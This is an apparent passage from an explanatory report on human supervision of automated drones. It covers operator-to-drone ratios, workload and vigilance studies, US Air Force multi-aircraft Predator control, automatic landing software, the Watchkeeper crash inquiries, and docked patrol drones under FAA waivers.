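| Measure | Two operators, two drones | One operator, two drones | One operator with aids, two drones | Three operators, three drones | One operator with aids, three drones |
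|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missed vehicles leaving | 2% | 2% | 3% | 1% | 3% |
| Missed vehicles entering | 3% | 4% | 3% | 1% | 3% |
| Missed suspicious vehicles | 0.5% | 0.7% | 0.5% | 0% | 0.5% |
| Repeated reports of one vehicle | 15% | 5% | 5% | 25% | 8% |
| Time for the mission to stabilize | 10 min | 6 min | 2 min | 13 min | 3.5 min |

With two drones, adding a second person made almost no difference to what the crew missed. The pair also took longer to settle into the task and made repeat reports of the same vehicle three times as often as a single operator, because neither knew what the other had already reported. They described the work as so calm that it was boring, while people working alone called it challenging but manageable. With three drones, the team missed less than the single operator, despite having no aids, but a quarter of its reports were repeats.

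Four drones were too many for single operators and for teams of four. Single operators felt lost among the four video feeds, and some stopped looking at one of them. The teams talked constantly but still sent many duplicate reports.

The advantage of a team therefore depends on how much the views overlap. One person can connect two pictures of the same street without having to tell a teammate, but must divide their attention between pictures of unrelated places. Porat and colleagues aimed for two drones per operator, a third when needed, and up to six if the operator only supervised and the areas were related. These numbers are well below the 15 drones that one person could watch for faults. A claim that one person can handle a certain number of drones therefore means little without a description of the task.

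### Overload when demands coincide

The fan-out equation uses average times, which may not show when an operator is overloaded. In a hypothetical case, one person supervises 30 drones, each of which needs two minutes of help every 10 flight hours. Over 10 hours the drones need 60 minutes of help in total, or 10 percent of the operator's time. With a neglect time of 598 minutes and an interaction time of 2 minutes, fan-out is 300, ten times the fleet size. If the requests arrive at random, queueing theory gives an average wait of about seven seconds.

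Now suppose a storm reaches the area and all 30 drones need their two minutes of help at once. The operator has an hour of work, so the last drone waits 58 minutes and the average wait is 29 minutes. The long-run workload barely changes, because the storm only brings forward help that would otherwise have been spread over the day. A second operator would cut the hour to 30 minutes, which may still be too long for a drone with 20 minutes of battery left.

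Random faults rarely cause such a pile-up, because a worn motor on one drone doesn't affect the others. Weather, a closed landing site or a failed radio network affects many drones at once. An organization planning for these events needs to know how long each drone can safely wait, as well as how long help takes. Breslow and colleagues (2014), whose work Rey-Becerra and Wischniewski describe, modeled this by comparing the operator's workload with the time available before a robot comes to harm. If most of the 30 drones can land by themselves, the operator can spend the hour on the few that can't.

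A smaller backlog formed in Cummings and Mitchell's simulator. In the busy session with software that made suggestions, most of the queueing time came from a few long queues near the end, when several difficult changes of plan coincided. The participants had been rearranging the schedule to prevent such a backlog.

Switching between drones also takes effort, because the operator has to work out where the second drone is and what it was doing. Cummings and Mitchell could tell from mouse clicks when an operator began working on a new drone, but not how long the operator took to reorient. Ruff and Calhoun describe a display that helps with this step. It rose from the first drone's camera view to a computer-generated view high above the ground, then descended to the second drone. This delayed the new picture by several seconds but helped people decide where to point the camera. The results favored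 a partly automatic version, in which the operator controlled the high view.

### Slow detection when little happens

A drone may wait for help because an overloaded operator can't get to a known problem, or because an underloaded operator hasn't noticed that anything is wrong. The fan-out equation adds these two delays together, although they call for different remedies. More staff or fewer drones will shorten a queue, but may leave each operator with even less to do and more time for their attention to drift.

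The best-known study of boredom in drone supervision is *Boredom and Distraction in Multiple Unmanned Vehicle Supervisory Control* (Cummings and colleagues, 2013). Participants supervised several simulated vehicles for four hours, and the software needed their input only once every 10, 20 or 30 minutes. They were distracted almost half the time. The best performer was attentive for most of the session. The runner-up was distracted for nearly a third of it but periodically looked back at the screen, and scored only about 1 percent lower.

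Together with the vigilance studies that Bainbridge cited, this result suggests that regular checks may be a more realistic aim than unbroken attention. Regular checks are enough for requests that can wait until the next one, but a ten-minute gap is too long when an aircraft is on a collision course.

Problems in Cummings and Mitchell's experiment went unnoticed for longer in the busy session than in the quiet one, so boredom is not the only reason people miss them. The researchers counted a problem as unnoticed when a drone needed attention and the participant was not working on anything else. This measure probably includes both time spent daydreaming and time spent studying the wrong part of the screen, because a computer log doesn't show which the person was doing, but the drone is delayed in either case.

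Porat and colleagues dealt with slow detection more successfully than with overload. Their route alert cut the detection delay from three minutes to five seconds without requiring the operator to concentrate harder. But an operator who is looking elsewhere may not notice an alert on a screen full of icons, so engineers have tried signals that people can feel.

Wang, Xing and colleagues tested a vibrating vest on 18 people at Cranfield University in Britain (*Human Situational Awareness and Workload during Heterogeneous Autonomous Vehicle Hazard Monitoring*, 2026). Participants monitored a simulated car or drone, one at a time, while up to three other vehicles approached it from different directions. Hazards could appear at 8 positions around the car, all on one level, or at 14 positions around the drone, on three levels. The vest buzzed on the back to show a hazard's direction, and on the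 chest or stomach if the hazard was above or below the drone. Participants used the screens alone, the vest alone, or both.

Participants rated their situation awareness lower for the drone than for the car, with average scores of 16.0 and 21.3 when they used screens alone. They also rated their workload higher for the drone. The extra height levels gave them more to keep track of, which suggests that results from ground robots may not fully apply to aircraft. When participants used the vest, alone or with the screens, their awareness score for the drone rose to 21.5, and their workload did not change significantly.

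The awareness scores came from the Situation Awareness Rating Technique, a questionnaire that participants filled in after each trial. Wang and colleagues cite earlier work linking its scores more to confidence than to accurate knowledge, so the vest may have made people feel better informed without improving their ability to locate hazards as much. Each trial began with about ten seconds of normal driving or flight, then a sound announced the hazard, and participants could take as long as they liked to answer. The study therefore did not test whether a bored operator, in the third hour of a quiet patrol, would notice a hazard without such a warning.

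### Volunteers and short sessions

Lim, Choi and Yang (2019), in *Adaptive Ground Control System of Multiple-UAV Operators in a Simulated Environment*, tested a typical group of volunteers, 30 people recruited at a university in Seoul with an average age of 23. They gave them about 10 minutes of instruction and a short practice. Six simulated drones flew themselves in and out of target zones. Each time a drone entered a zone, which happened 170 times, the participant looked for a text box in a photograph and clicked one of two buttons to show whether it was there.

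An experimental station that showed how much time was left for each task, and which drone to deal with first, raised the completion rate from 95.4 to 97.3 percent. Everyone did the same work with both versions, so the comparison is useful for judging the display, but it does little to show that one person can supervise six real drones. Participants had practiced every kind of request, and no request involved a fault, an intruding aircraft or a decision about where to land.

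Short simulator sessions also make problems more frequent than they would be in real flights. Cummings and Mitchell's participants had to change a plan every two to four minutes, in a simulation that ran several times faster than real time. If a drone needs help only once in 10 flight hours, a volunteer in a half-hour session would probably see no requests unless the researchers added them, and the volunteer would then be expecting them. Such an experiment can't show what happens to attention over a night shift, or to skill after six months in which the software has handled everything. Bainbridge expected supervisors to do worst under those conditions.

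Trained operators may do better than students because they recognize faults and know which ones can wait, but long experience of software that works may make them worse at noticing a failure. Porat and colleagues' operators were overloaded despite their experience, but the groups were small, with five to ten men in their twenties from similar military backgrounds. The same people also tested one display after another, so practice may explain part of the improvement in the fault-monitoring study.

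The wider literature focuses more on ground robots than on drones. In Rey-Becerra and Wischniewski's review, which excluded military work, only about 17 percent of the studies used drones alone. Few researchers looked for the number of robots beyond which adding another stops improving the result. That number was about six in one study and nine in two others. Most ground robots can stop while they wait for the operator, so a long wait is less dangerous for them than for an aircraft. Later studies have involved far larger groups, including one by Oregon State University and the delivery company Wing, and another with 100 robots.

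### Multi-aircraft control of the Predator

The US Air Force tried multi-aircraft control on real aircraft before most of these studies appeared. A Predator pilot could spend hours circling over one place. The Air Force Institute of Technology (AFIT) later stated the reasoning as a hypothesis that pilots could use their idle time to control additional drones, so the service would need fewer pilots.

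According to the U.S. Air Force's *Predators fly first four-ship sorties*, a test unit had one pilot control two Predators at once over southern Nevada on 12 and 13 September 2005, and four on the next two days. The unit had spent six months preparing the training and safety plans. While the pilot used one aircraft to attack a target, the other three were to fly nearby on standby. Each aircraft still had its own sensor operator, who worked the camera.

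This division of work followed the logic of fan-out. A Predator circling on autopilot has a long neglect time, and its sensor operator can keep watching the ground without the pilot. When an aircraft attacks, its neglect time falls to almost zero, so the plan could work only if the other three needed little attention from the pilot.

The system became operational in March 2006, and a squadron used it on missions over Iraq while its pilots were still training. *Nellis unit incorporates newest Predator control system* (Dumboski, 2006) reports that the pilots had moved from controlling one and two aircraft to three by July, and that the squadron expected them to reach four by January 2007. Its director of operations, Kenneth Gates, valued the extra flights per pilot and per ground station because stations were limited. The commander of the test unit said his pilots were impressed by the displays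 and by how well they could keep track of the aircraft. Both accounts are Air Force publicity and give no figures for workload, errors or missed events.

The system did not become the normal way of flying Predators. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Expanding Creech UAV Capabilities* quotes an Air Force general saying that Creech Air Force Base in Nevada had one console from which a pilot could handle four aircraft. In May 2009 the Air Force chief of staff, Norton Schwartz, said that the service flew each Predator with one crew from one ground station, which he called a "very Neanderthal way of operating". He still thought that one crew could fly several. According to SatNews (2009), citing Air Force Times, continuous Predator and Reaper patrols over Iraq and Afghanistan had grown from 11 in 2007 to 33. The Air Force was still not using multi-aircraft control widely, even though the pilot shortage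 that had made it attractive was getting worse.

An official reason is hard to find, but a study of pilots' workload suggests a likely one. McGrogan and Schneider (2011), in *Architecture Based Workload Analysis of UAS Multi-Aircraft Control*, built a computer model of a Predator pilot's tasks. They scored each task by how much it demanded of the pilot's sight, hearing, thinking and other capacities, and added a penalty when two tasks competed for the same capacity. After talking with serving Predator pilots, they set 60 as the score above which a sustained load would probably hurt performance.

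On quiet missions with one or two aircraft, the modeled pilot's workload score was below 25 for 91 percent of the time and never reached 60. On quiet missions with four aircraft, it was above 60 for 21 percent of the time, or about 38 minutes of a three-hour shift. When the researchers added a dynamic event, such as an attack or an emergency, the score regularly exceeded 100. Much of the workload came from overlapping tasks and from communications, because the pilot had to talk with a separate set of people making requests of each aircraft, and an autopilot does not shorten those conversations.

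The figures come from a model, not from pilots flying four aircraft, and the model omitted ways people cope, such as postponing a task or handing it to someone else. But they are consistent with the problem of tasks arising at the same time. The Air Force wanted Predators because they could find, follow and strike targets, so the busy periods were central to the job.

One proposed remedy was a ground station with a second pilot's seat, from which an on-call pilot could take over any aircraft in trouble. This would be a form of m:N operation and would reduce the savings. McGrogan and Schneider also reported a separate staffing simulation in which quiet aircraft shared a pilot and busy ones had a pilot each. The number of pilots fell by 45 percent with two aircraft per pilot, 60 percent with three and 67 percent with four, so most of the benefit came from adding the second aircraft. The simulation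 set no limit on pilot workload.

The reduction in total crew was smaller still, because each Predator still needed its own sensor operator and mission intelligence coordinator, who dealt with the people requesting information. Four aircraft flown separately needed 12 people on duty. Under one pilot they needed 9, or 10 with an on-call pilot, a reduction of 17 to 25 percent.

Automation also competed with sensors for money and engineering time. When Air Force Times asked Schwartz whether the service would accept the automation needed to fly several drones, he replied that it had to decide what to install first. With troops on the ground going through doors and windows, he said, "You put sensors on first."

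GAO, the federal government's audit office, told Congress in 2016 that the Air Force had remained short of drone pilots in recent years, mostly because demand had grown. When the Air Force released a plan for small drones that year, Brandon Baker, its director of remotely piloted aircraft capabilities, told Air & Space Forces Magazine that people were still physically flying Predators and Reapers from ground stations, which "can't happen in the future". He wanted one pilot to be in charge of a fleet of small drones that could largely operate by themselves, with a person still deciding on airstrikes.

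## Automatic takeoff and landing on large military drones, 2000s to 2026

Landing was one of the tasks that Reaper pilots had to do by hand. Because satellite links add a delay, the Air Force kept a separate crew at the airfield to take off and land by direct radio, while a distant crew flew the rest of the mission. Software that lands the aircraft can make the airfield crew unnecessary. The remaining crew then supervises the landing instead of flying it, during the part of the flight that leaves the least time to correct a mistake.

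The Defence Safety Authority's *Service Inquiry Watchkeeper 006* (2016) provides an unusually detailed public description of such software. Watchkeeper was a British Army surveillance drone with a wingspan of almost 11 meters and a maximum weight of 500 kilograms. Its operators could not move the control surfaces themselves, but sent commands to an onboard computer that flew the aircraft. One Watchkeeper dived into a runway in November 2015, and the inquiry goes through the landing sequence to explain why.

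### An automatic landing, step by step

The ground crew places a radar and a reference beacon at surveyed points beside the runway, and the flight plan stores the intended touchdown point. As the aircraft approaches, the radar tracks a beacon on board and the ground station sends the aircraft steering information over the data link. The aircraft also carries two units that combine satellite navigation with inertial navigation, which works out position from measured accelerations and turns. The software uses the position from the radar or from satellite navigation, whichever is more accurate. The aircraft measures its height by air pressure for most of the flight and with two laser altimeters close to the ground.

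A normal landing then has seven steps:

1. The aircraft flies past the runway in the opposite direction to the landing, holding 65 knots.
2. At the connect point, the last waypoint on the route, it lowers its flaps, slows to about 55 knots and switches on the laser altimeters. It then moves onto a glide path that slopes down at 3 degrees.
3. At least 1,200 meters from touchdown, staying on the glide path becomes the software's first priority.
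4. Between 2,000 and 500 meters from touchdown, the software starts using the laser altimeters to correct errors in the satellite height.
5. At 7 meters above the runway, the aircraft flares, which means that it raises its nose to descend more gently. The slope falls to 1.5 degrees. The aircraft then swings its nose into line with the runway, since in a crosswind it has been flying slightly sideways.
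6. At 1 meter, the software begins looking for a touchdown. Once it has confirmed one, it uses the tail to press the nosewheel onto the runway for steering, and sets the engine to idle.
7. A hook under the aircraft catches a cable across the runway. Watchkeeper has no wheel brakes.

In still air, an aircraft flying at 55 knots on the steeper slope sinks about 1.5 meters every second. The flare halves that.

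The Hermes 450, Watchkeeper's forerunner, detected touchdown with a switch on its landing gear. Some of these switches failed, and Watchkeeper was supposed to use rough airstrips that could damage one, so its designers replaced the switch with a calculation. When the main wheels hit the runway, they push the aircraft upward, and the nose drops as the front wheel comes down. The software takes a measure of upward acceleration, in meters per second squared, and subtracts the rate at which the nose is rising, in degrees per second. A result above 7 for a tenth of a second counts as a touchdown. For example, if the acceleration is 3 and the nose is dropping at 5 degrees per second, the result is 3 − (−5), or 8.

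An aircraft can also move this way in the air, so the software has two safeguards. It normally applies the test only when the laser altimeters read less than 1 meter. It also abandons the landing if the aircraft is not rolling freely on the runway 2.8 seconds after the first such reading.

### Failed inputs and automatic go-arounds

In a go-around, an aircraft breaks off its landing and climbs away for another attempt. If Watchkeeper's software aborts a landing before the connect point, the aircraft continues along its route. If the abort comes after that point but before the aircraft is rolling freely, the aircraft switches to takeoff mode and flies to a stored go-around point. If it comes later still, the aircraft stays on the runway until the cable stops it. The crew can also order an abort with a key.

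The software responds to most problems in the same way, but the crew can tell it in advance to ignore some of them.

| Problem during the landing | What the software does | Can the crew override it separately? |
|---|---|---|
| Ground radar data are poor or missing | Aborts | Yes |
| Satellite-inertial position is inaccurate | Aborts | Yes |
| Satellite-inertial units fail | Aborts | No |
| A laser altimeter fails, or the two disagree | Aborts | Yes, by choosing one altimeter |
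| Aircraft strays too far to one side | Aborts | Yes |
| Link to the ground station fails | Aborts, then follows the lost-link procedure | Yes |
| Flight computer switches to its backup | Aborts | No |
| Airspeed is too low or too high | Aborts | No |
| Aircraft bounces too hard | Aborts | No |
| Software does not confirm a touchdown in time | Aborts | No |
| Engine fails | Follows a separate engine-failure procedure | No |

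Another control, the master override, cancels every automatic abort and leaves only the crew's own abort key. Thales, the main contractor, recommended it for cases in which a go-around could put people at greater risk. The overrides also had a known fault in which the one labeled for altitude deviation acted as the ground proximity override, and vice versa.

Takeoff uses the same position sources. The software steers the aircraft along the runway with the nosewheel and uses a different set of motion limits to detect when it has left the ground. The aircraft then climbs away on the planned route. The cable can stop an aircraft after an aborted takeoff.

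### The Reaper's automatic takeoff and landing

The MQ-9 Reaper made its first automatic landing in August 2018, and testing finished on 6 October 2020. The tests included strong crosswinds, heavier loads and a landing with the link lost, according to the U.S. Air Force's *MQ-9 Program Office completes ATLC testing*. The aircraft also surveyed possible runways from the air. With automatic landing, an MQ-9 that loses its link can land instead of flying on until its fuel runs out, as one did in May 2017, provided its stored plan leads to a suitable runway.

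Operational test pilots first tried the system on 26 February 2021 at Creech Air Force Base in Nevada. *556th TES successfully launch, land first Creech AFB ATLC test* (Rio Rosado, 2021) describes how the pilot activates a planned flight profile and then monitors it. Mountains surround Creech, so the squadron's project officer worked with General Atomics to design a landing pattern that kept clear of them.

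Those pilots used a direct radio link. The larger change came in July 2021, when crews at Nellis Air Force Base, more than 50 miles from Creech, controlled a whole flight by satellite. The aircraft took off from Creech, landed at Cannon Air Force Base in New Mexico, taxied, took off again and flew back. The next day the crews did the same at Holloman, another base in New Mexico.

Under the original procedure, a Reaper had to taxi along a runway while its crew marked the reference points electronically, so it could not land automatically at an airfield that no Reaper had visited. On the flight to Cannon, the crew took the points from camera imagery instead, and on the flight to Holloman they used the targeting pod. According to the U.S. Air Force's *MQ-9 Agile Combat Employment* (2021), the pilots and sensor operators had never performed an MQ-9 takeoff or landing.

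With automatic takeoff and landing, the airfield no longer needs the pilots and sensor operators who deployed there only to launch and recover aircraft. Rio Rosado reports that they could expect fewer deployments. Ground crews still have to refuel, arm and repair a Reaper that operates from the airfield. The crew controlling the aircraft by satellite has to survey the runway or check the stored points, start the sequence, watch the speed and path, and decide what to do if the landing goes wrong.

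That job requires its own training. In August 2021 the 489th Attack Squadron became the first attack squadron in its wing to use the system. To qualify, crew members had to complete hours of classroom work, a standardized test, a simulator session on emergencies, and local flights (Bernard, 2021, *489th ATKS utilizes new MQ-9 Capability*). The squadron's commander expected that the system would eventually allow landings in stronger winds and poorer visibility. The Air Force has since included satellite takeoffs and landings in student training.

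The July flights are good evidence that a crew can supervise a routine automatic landing without knowing how to land by hand. They were planned tests with no reported failures, so they are much weaker evidence about emergencies. The Air Force's announcements also leave out how many automatic landings crews had made and how many they had aborted.

Newer military drones are designed with automatic landing from the start. Britain bought the Protector, a newer relative of the Reaper, with automatic takeoff and landing by satellite. The YFQ-44A, a jet-powered combat drone that Anduril built for the US Air Force, made its first flight in October 2025 with nobody steering it by stick and throttle. Its operator presses a button to order the landing and then watches.

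### The Watchkeeper crashes of 2014 and 2015

On 16 October 2014 a Watchkeeper was coming in to land at West Wales Airport as the weather worsened. Its crew were civilian contractors, and UAS Vision reports that they included two experienced former Royal Air Force pilots. The crew selected the master override to make sure the drone landed before a storm arrived, according to The Register's *Poor software design led to second £1m Army spy drone crash* (2016).

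Reflections from the wet runway gave the laser altimeters false readings. When the master override is on and the software detects an altimeter fault late in the approach, it stops using the altimeters and starts checking for touchdown at 20 meters instead of 1. A gust then caused a movement that met the software's test for touchdown. The software began its after-landing actions and pushed the nose down while the aircraft was still 10 to 15 feet up, according to FlightGlobal.

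In February 2015 the Military Aviation Authority issued safety advice about the software. The Ministry of Defence team responsible for Watchkeeper thought the same weather was unlikely to recur, and that an aircraft that crashed would probably hit the runway rather than a person. It therefore treated the fault as a limit on the aircraft's capability, not a safety problem. Thales suggested several changes, including a physical sensor on the wheels. The team then waited for the crash inquiry to report, and Thales waited for the team's instructions. The Army had resumed flying in March.

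On 2 November 2015 an Army crew launched a drone from Boscombe Down in southern England in fog, with 150 meters of visibility. When the drone returned that afternoon, the landing radar was not working, so the aircraft used satellite navigation. The crew also selected the altitude deviation override, as their reference cards instructed for low cloud. Because of the swapped labels, this canceled the ground-proximity aborts that cloud tended to trigger.

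The aircraft automatically aborted its first two approaches. Both times, laser light reflected off cloud just below the connect point, and the altimeters read less than a meter when the aircraft was more than 300 feet up. The software began checking for a touchdown but timed out, and the aircraft went around. The crew saw a message that the landing status had timed out, and on the second approach the display also briefly showed a bounce. After the first abort, they commanded another landing, expecting the aircraft to rejoin the approach, but it turned toward the start of the landing route and they had to abort that too. After the second, they talked with the officer who had authorized the flight and selected the master override.

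| Time before impact | Height | What happened on the third approach |
|---|---|---|
| 62 seconds | 362 feet | The altimeters read 0.34 and 0.94 meters, and the software began looking for a touchdown |
| 61 seconds | Not listed | The nose dropped toward the glide path, and the software recorded a touchdown and then a bounce |
| 59 seconds | Not listed | The time limit expired, but the master override prevented an abort |
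| 58 seconds | 325 feet | The software recorded the aircraft as on the ground |
| 22 seconds | 136 feet | The software rejected both altimeters but kept the aircraft's status as on the ground |
| 1.7 seconds | About 23 feet | The aircraft reached the flare point, and the software skipped to its after-landing actions |
| 0 seconds | Runway | The aircraft hit the ground 35 degrees nose down |

The false touchdown happened because the aircraft was too high when it joined the glide path at the connect point, and it lowered its nose at up to 12 degrees per second. The acceleration was in the opposite direction to that of a real touchdown, but the nose dropped fast enough for acceleration minus pitch rate to exceed 7 anyway. For example, an acceleration of −3 and a pitch rate of −12 give −3 − (−12) = 9.

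### Sensors, software, crew and training

The altimeters were working, but they were measuring the distance to cloud in front of them. The manufacturer gave their effective range as up to 50 meters, and the connect point was about 110 meters up, so a true reading of the ground was unlikely there. The mistake was in the software, which used the readings without comparing them with the height from air pressure or satellite navigation. It did make a comparison at 136 feet, but it did not then recheck the touchdown that the earlier readings had allowed it to record.

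The inquiry therefore named three direct causes: the use of laser height at the connect point, the cloud, and the software's logic. It counted the master override as one of 11 contributing factors. This is fair to the crew, because no override should make an aircraft dive at the runway. But the crew switched off the abort rules, which had already prevented a crash twice that afternoon.

The crew could have circled, called the weather office or asked the manufacturer for advice, because the aircraft had taken off with fuel for about 14 hours and had used less than five hours' worth. The captain reported feeling under pressure to land within the crew's permitted duty hours, despite knowing that plenty remained. The captain was also aware that it would soon be dark. The crew thought air traffic controllers were becoming irritated, though the recordings contained no sign of it. No other aircraft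 was due to use the airfield, and the crew knew they could probably have extended their runway booking.

Their training and manuals had not prepared them to make this decision well. The Defence Safety Authority (2016) found that the aircraft's documents had too little information about the landing phase, that there were no limits on cloud or visibility for landing, and that a technical manual described Watchkeeper as an all-weather aircraft. Thales had restricted its own landings in cloud at West Wales since 2013, but neither the Army operators at Boscombe Down nor the ministry's airworthiness authority knew. The authorizing officer had no training specific to that role and did not put on a headset during the discussion. The flying supervisor was not qualified on Watchkeeper and learned of the difficulty only after the crash.

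The investigators never understood the software well enough to say whether other conditions could make it falsely detect a touchdown, so it was unrealistic to expect a crew to work this out between two approaches. The inquiry recommended changing the logic so that after-landing actions could not begin in the air, searching for other triggers, and giving crews a proper manual.

Two more Watchkeepers crashed in early 2017. Janes reports that ice in an airspeed probe disrupted the first aircraft's flight controls and it stalled, and that a computer failure probably caused the second crash. It also quotes criticism of the ministry for "not fully understanding how the Watchkeeper works".

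### The engine cut of June 2018

On 13 June 2018 a Watchkeeper flown by the Army's 47th Regiment Royal Artillery touched down beyond its planned landing point at West Wales Airport. The software began an automatic go-around, and the crew cut the engine. The aircraft hit a tree near a school. *ASN Wikibase Occurrence # 212135*, a user-edited Aviation Safety Network record, lists the accident under initial climb because of the go-around. It lists no deaths.

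Cutting the engine is a sensible way to stop an aircraft that is running off a runway, but it is dangerous once the aircraft has started to climb, because the aircraft needs power to finish the go-around. The software switches the aircraft from landing to climbing without the crew's approval, and the change can take seconds. An operator who decides to cut the engine while the aircraft is on the ground may therefore do so after it has left the ground.

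The Ministry of Defence (2019) removed passages from its crash report before releasing it, partly because they contained a contractor's technical details. Such omissions make it harder for other organizations that fly drones to learn how landing software can mislead a crew. *Military Drone Crashed Into A Tree In Wales, MOD Report Reveals* (Forces News, 2019) reports that five of the Army's 54 Watchkeepers had been wrecked by the time the report was released. In November 2024, the British government announced that it would retire the Watchkeeper.

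In all three landing accidents, the crew noticed that something was wrong, or might soon be, and took an action that removed a protection. In 2014 and 2015 the protection was the automatic abort, and in 2018 it was the power for a go-around already in progress. From Bainbridge's argument, one would instead expect supervisors to notice a problem too late. Leaving the software alone would have been safer in 2015, at least for another attempt, but that can't be a general rule because the same software contained the fault that made the aircraft dive.

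### Can a crew that never lands by hand rescue a landing?

In the 2015 crash, it was practically impossible for a pilot to save the aircraft by hand once the dive had begun. The aircraft hit the runway less than two seconds after reaching the flare point. A pilot with a stick would have had to recognize the dive on a screen, in thick fog, and correct it over a delayed link.

For almost a minute before that, the crew could also have saved the aircraft by pressing the abort key, which required no flying skill. The key worked even with the master override on, and any abort reset the aircraft's status from on the ground to in the air. The displays had briefly shown a bounce while the aircraft was more than 300 feet up. A bounce can only follow a touchdown, so a crew who knew the logic could have realized that the software had recorded a false touchdown.

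At least two members of the 2014 crew had plenty of flying skill, yet the crew made the same choice as the less experienced crew a year later. The two crashes suggest that flying experience can't replace knowing how the landing software works, though two cases are too few to show that such experience is useless to a supervisor.

Even a pilot on board, with an outside view and no link delay, may get control back too late. On 12 January 2009 a business jet was landing on autopilot at Luton, near London, when something, probably a gust, disturbed it at about 210 feet. The autopilot was disengaged below 10 feet. The Air Accidents Investigation Branch's *BD700 Global Express, N618WF, 12 January 2009* concludes that the pilot did not have time to keep the left wingtip from striking the runway.

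Losing the skill of landing by hand matters more when a crew has time to use it. A Reaper crew beside the runway can land by hand over a direct link, for instance if the automatic system fails while the aircraft is still circling. Bainbridge's argument suggests that this skill will fade as crews make fewer landings, but it is not known how quickly this happens to drone pilots. The satellite crews of July 2021 never had the skill, so their case doesn't show how fast it fades. The pilots in Rehder and colleagues' simulator landed by hand with a two-second delay, but they were flying by hand from the start and did not have to take over from software in a hurry.

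Aircraft such as Watchkeeper have no stick, so their operators have no hand-landing skill to lose and do not make the handling errors that were common on the Hunter and Pioneer. Watchkeeper's operators still needed practice at dealing with failures, and they were not getting enough. The inquiry found that the captain and the authorizing officer in 2015 had not met all the requirements for recent practice, and thought it unlikely that either had completed the prescribed emergency training. It also criticized the cut in the hours that instructors were required to spend at the controls, both in the air and in the simulator.

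## Automated observation and patrol flights, 2000s to 2026

Once software can handle takeoff, flying the route and landing, most of the work left on a routine mission is observation. Engineers automated this in stages too, from pointing the camera to detecting what is in the image.

### From holding an orbit to spotting a person

The simplest observation flight is an orbit, a circle around a place of interest. The operator chooses the center, radius and height. The software measures the aircraft's distance from the center, compares it with the chosen radius and banks more or less steeply to correct the difference. The angle it needs depends on the speed over the ground:

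tan(bank angle) = speed² / (g × radius)

Here g is the acceleration of gravity, 9.8 meters per second squared. An aircraft flying at 35 meters per second in a circle with a radius of 500 meters needs a bank of 14 degrees in still air. In a wind of 10 meters per second, it needs 22 degrees when flying directly downwind and 7 degrees directly upwind.

Keeping the camera on a fixed point takes a second calculation. The camera hangs in a gimbal, a motorized mount that can turn it in any direction. The operator still has to choose the target. The software then calculates the direction from the aircraft to the target's coordinates, allows for the aircraft's tilt, and adjusts the gimbal many times a second. If the drone is 300 meters above a doorway and 400 meters away horizontally, the camera must point 37 degrees below the horizon. An error of one degree shifts the aim by about 9 meters at that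 distance, enough to lose the doorway in a zoomed-in view. The software can reduce such errors by matching features between successive frames.

A moving car has no fixed coordinates, so the operator usually marks it on the screen. The software estimates the car's speed from earlier frames and searches each new frame near the expected position for the patch that looks most like the car. It then turns the camera and moves the aircraft to keep up. A car traveling at 15 meters per second that passes behind a building for four seconds should reappear 60 meters farther on, unless it has turned or stopped. If a similar car comes out instead, the software may follow that one, so a person has to confirm that the software is following the right car and decide whether that car is still worth following.

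To cover an area, the software divides it into parallel strips and flies the drone along each in turn. From a height of 100 meters, a camera with a 60-degree field of view covers a strip about 115 meters wide. If neighboring strips overlap by a fifth, a square kilometer takes 11 passes, or about 20 minutes at 10 meters per second. Flying at half the height doubles both the detail and the number of passes. The operator chooses between detail and time, and has to remember that a person on foot can walk from an unsearched strip into one the drone has already searched.

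The hardest step is deciding what in the picture deserves attention. Software finds changes by aligning a new image with an old one of the same place and marking the parts that differ by more than a set amount, so a shadow that has moved can be marked as a change. A neural network trained on labeled pictures finds people or vehicles by scoring how closely each part of the image resembles one of them and flagging any score above a threshold. Neither method can establish whether a man beside a fence is a thief or a repairman.

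### HART: asking for a view instead of flying an aircraft

DARPA, the US military's research agency, made an early attempt to combine these functions. Its Heterogeneous Airborne Reconnaissance Team (HART) program, originally called HURT, let soldiers request a view of a place without controlling an aircraft.

In *The Potential Value Added from the Employment of the Heterogeneous Airborne Reconnaissance*, Magwood, Freeman and colleagues (2009) describe the problems this reconnaissance system addressed. Giving a drone a new task in Iraq or Afghanistan took 10 to 15 minutes, and someone on the ground had to describe by radio where the camera should look. Some of the smallest units could not receive live video from a drone flying directly over them.

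With HART, a soldier marked the place to be observed on a handheld computer. A command center collected the requests and ranked them by commanders' rules, which might give priority to troops under fire. The software chose an aircraft, planned its route and camera angles, and checked for conflicts with other air traffic. It then passed the instructions to that aircraft's own control system and sent the video back to the soldier. FlightGlobal's *One soldier able to command vehicles from terminal* describes an early demonstration over abandoned military housing in California, in which the system chose among four small drones. By April 2007 it was managing three tiers of aircraft at once, some as high as 6,000 feet, according to Aviation Today (2007).

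HART took over much of the job of deciding where each aircraft went, which is part of the outer control loop, but commanders' rules still determined who had to wait. The services disagreed about how to share drones, and software could not settle the dispute, though it could quickly apply either side's policy. The Air Force preferred central control and argued that the Army's practice of giving units their own drones left some drones idle. Army commanders feared that a central system would neglect their missions.

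Magwood and colleagues concluded that HART could shorten the 10 to 15 minutes, but they assumed that the system would meet its technical goals and did not observe its tests. The reports of success came from DARPA and the main contractor, Northrop Grumman. Shephard Media's *Northrop Grumman HART system nears deployment* says the company announced a successful field exercise in Utah in March 2011. Army Technology later reported that the Army was preparing to send HART to Afghanistan.

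### Drones that live in a box

HART managed aircraft that crews had already launched, whereas a docked drone needs no crew at the launch site. The dock is a weatherproof box, often on a roof or beside the equipment the drone inspects. At a set time, or when an alarm goes off, the lid opens and the drone takes off, flies a stored route and lands back on the box, which recharges it.

When the pilot in command is in another city and nobody is beside the drone, the equipment must let the pilot check remotely for hazards such as a cracked propeller or a child near the dock. The FAA's *Certificate of Waiver and Authorization* (2026) for Enhanced Patrol, a company in Tennessee, requires a remote dock to let the pilot judge whether the drone is fit to fly, make sure the area is clear and assess the local weather. The waiver lets the company depart from the rules that normally limit a pilot to one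 drone within sight.

Enhanced Patrol's pilots may each fly up to six drones. In May 2025 the FAA allowed one pilot to fly up to 30 docked Percepto drones. Its *Certificate of Waiver* (2025) requires these drones to stay below 200 feet and follow preplanned routes, though the pilot may fly one manually when necessary. A geofence, a boundary stored in the software, confines each drone to the site. The control station must alert the pilot to a lost link, a fault, an intruder or a drone leaving its area. Each drone also needs an independent system that can bring it down safely inside the site if the normal controls fail.

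The agency also requires that a failure on one drone not endanger the others. For another set of Percepto flights, including some in the Permian Basin oil region, the FAA's *Certificate of Waiver* (November 2025) lists events that require operations to stop, such as the loss of the satellite navigation signal or an outside aircraft entering the area. Jamming could cut off satellite navigation for every drone on a site at once, and the pilot would then depend on the automatic landings working.

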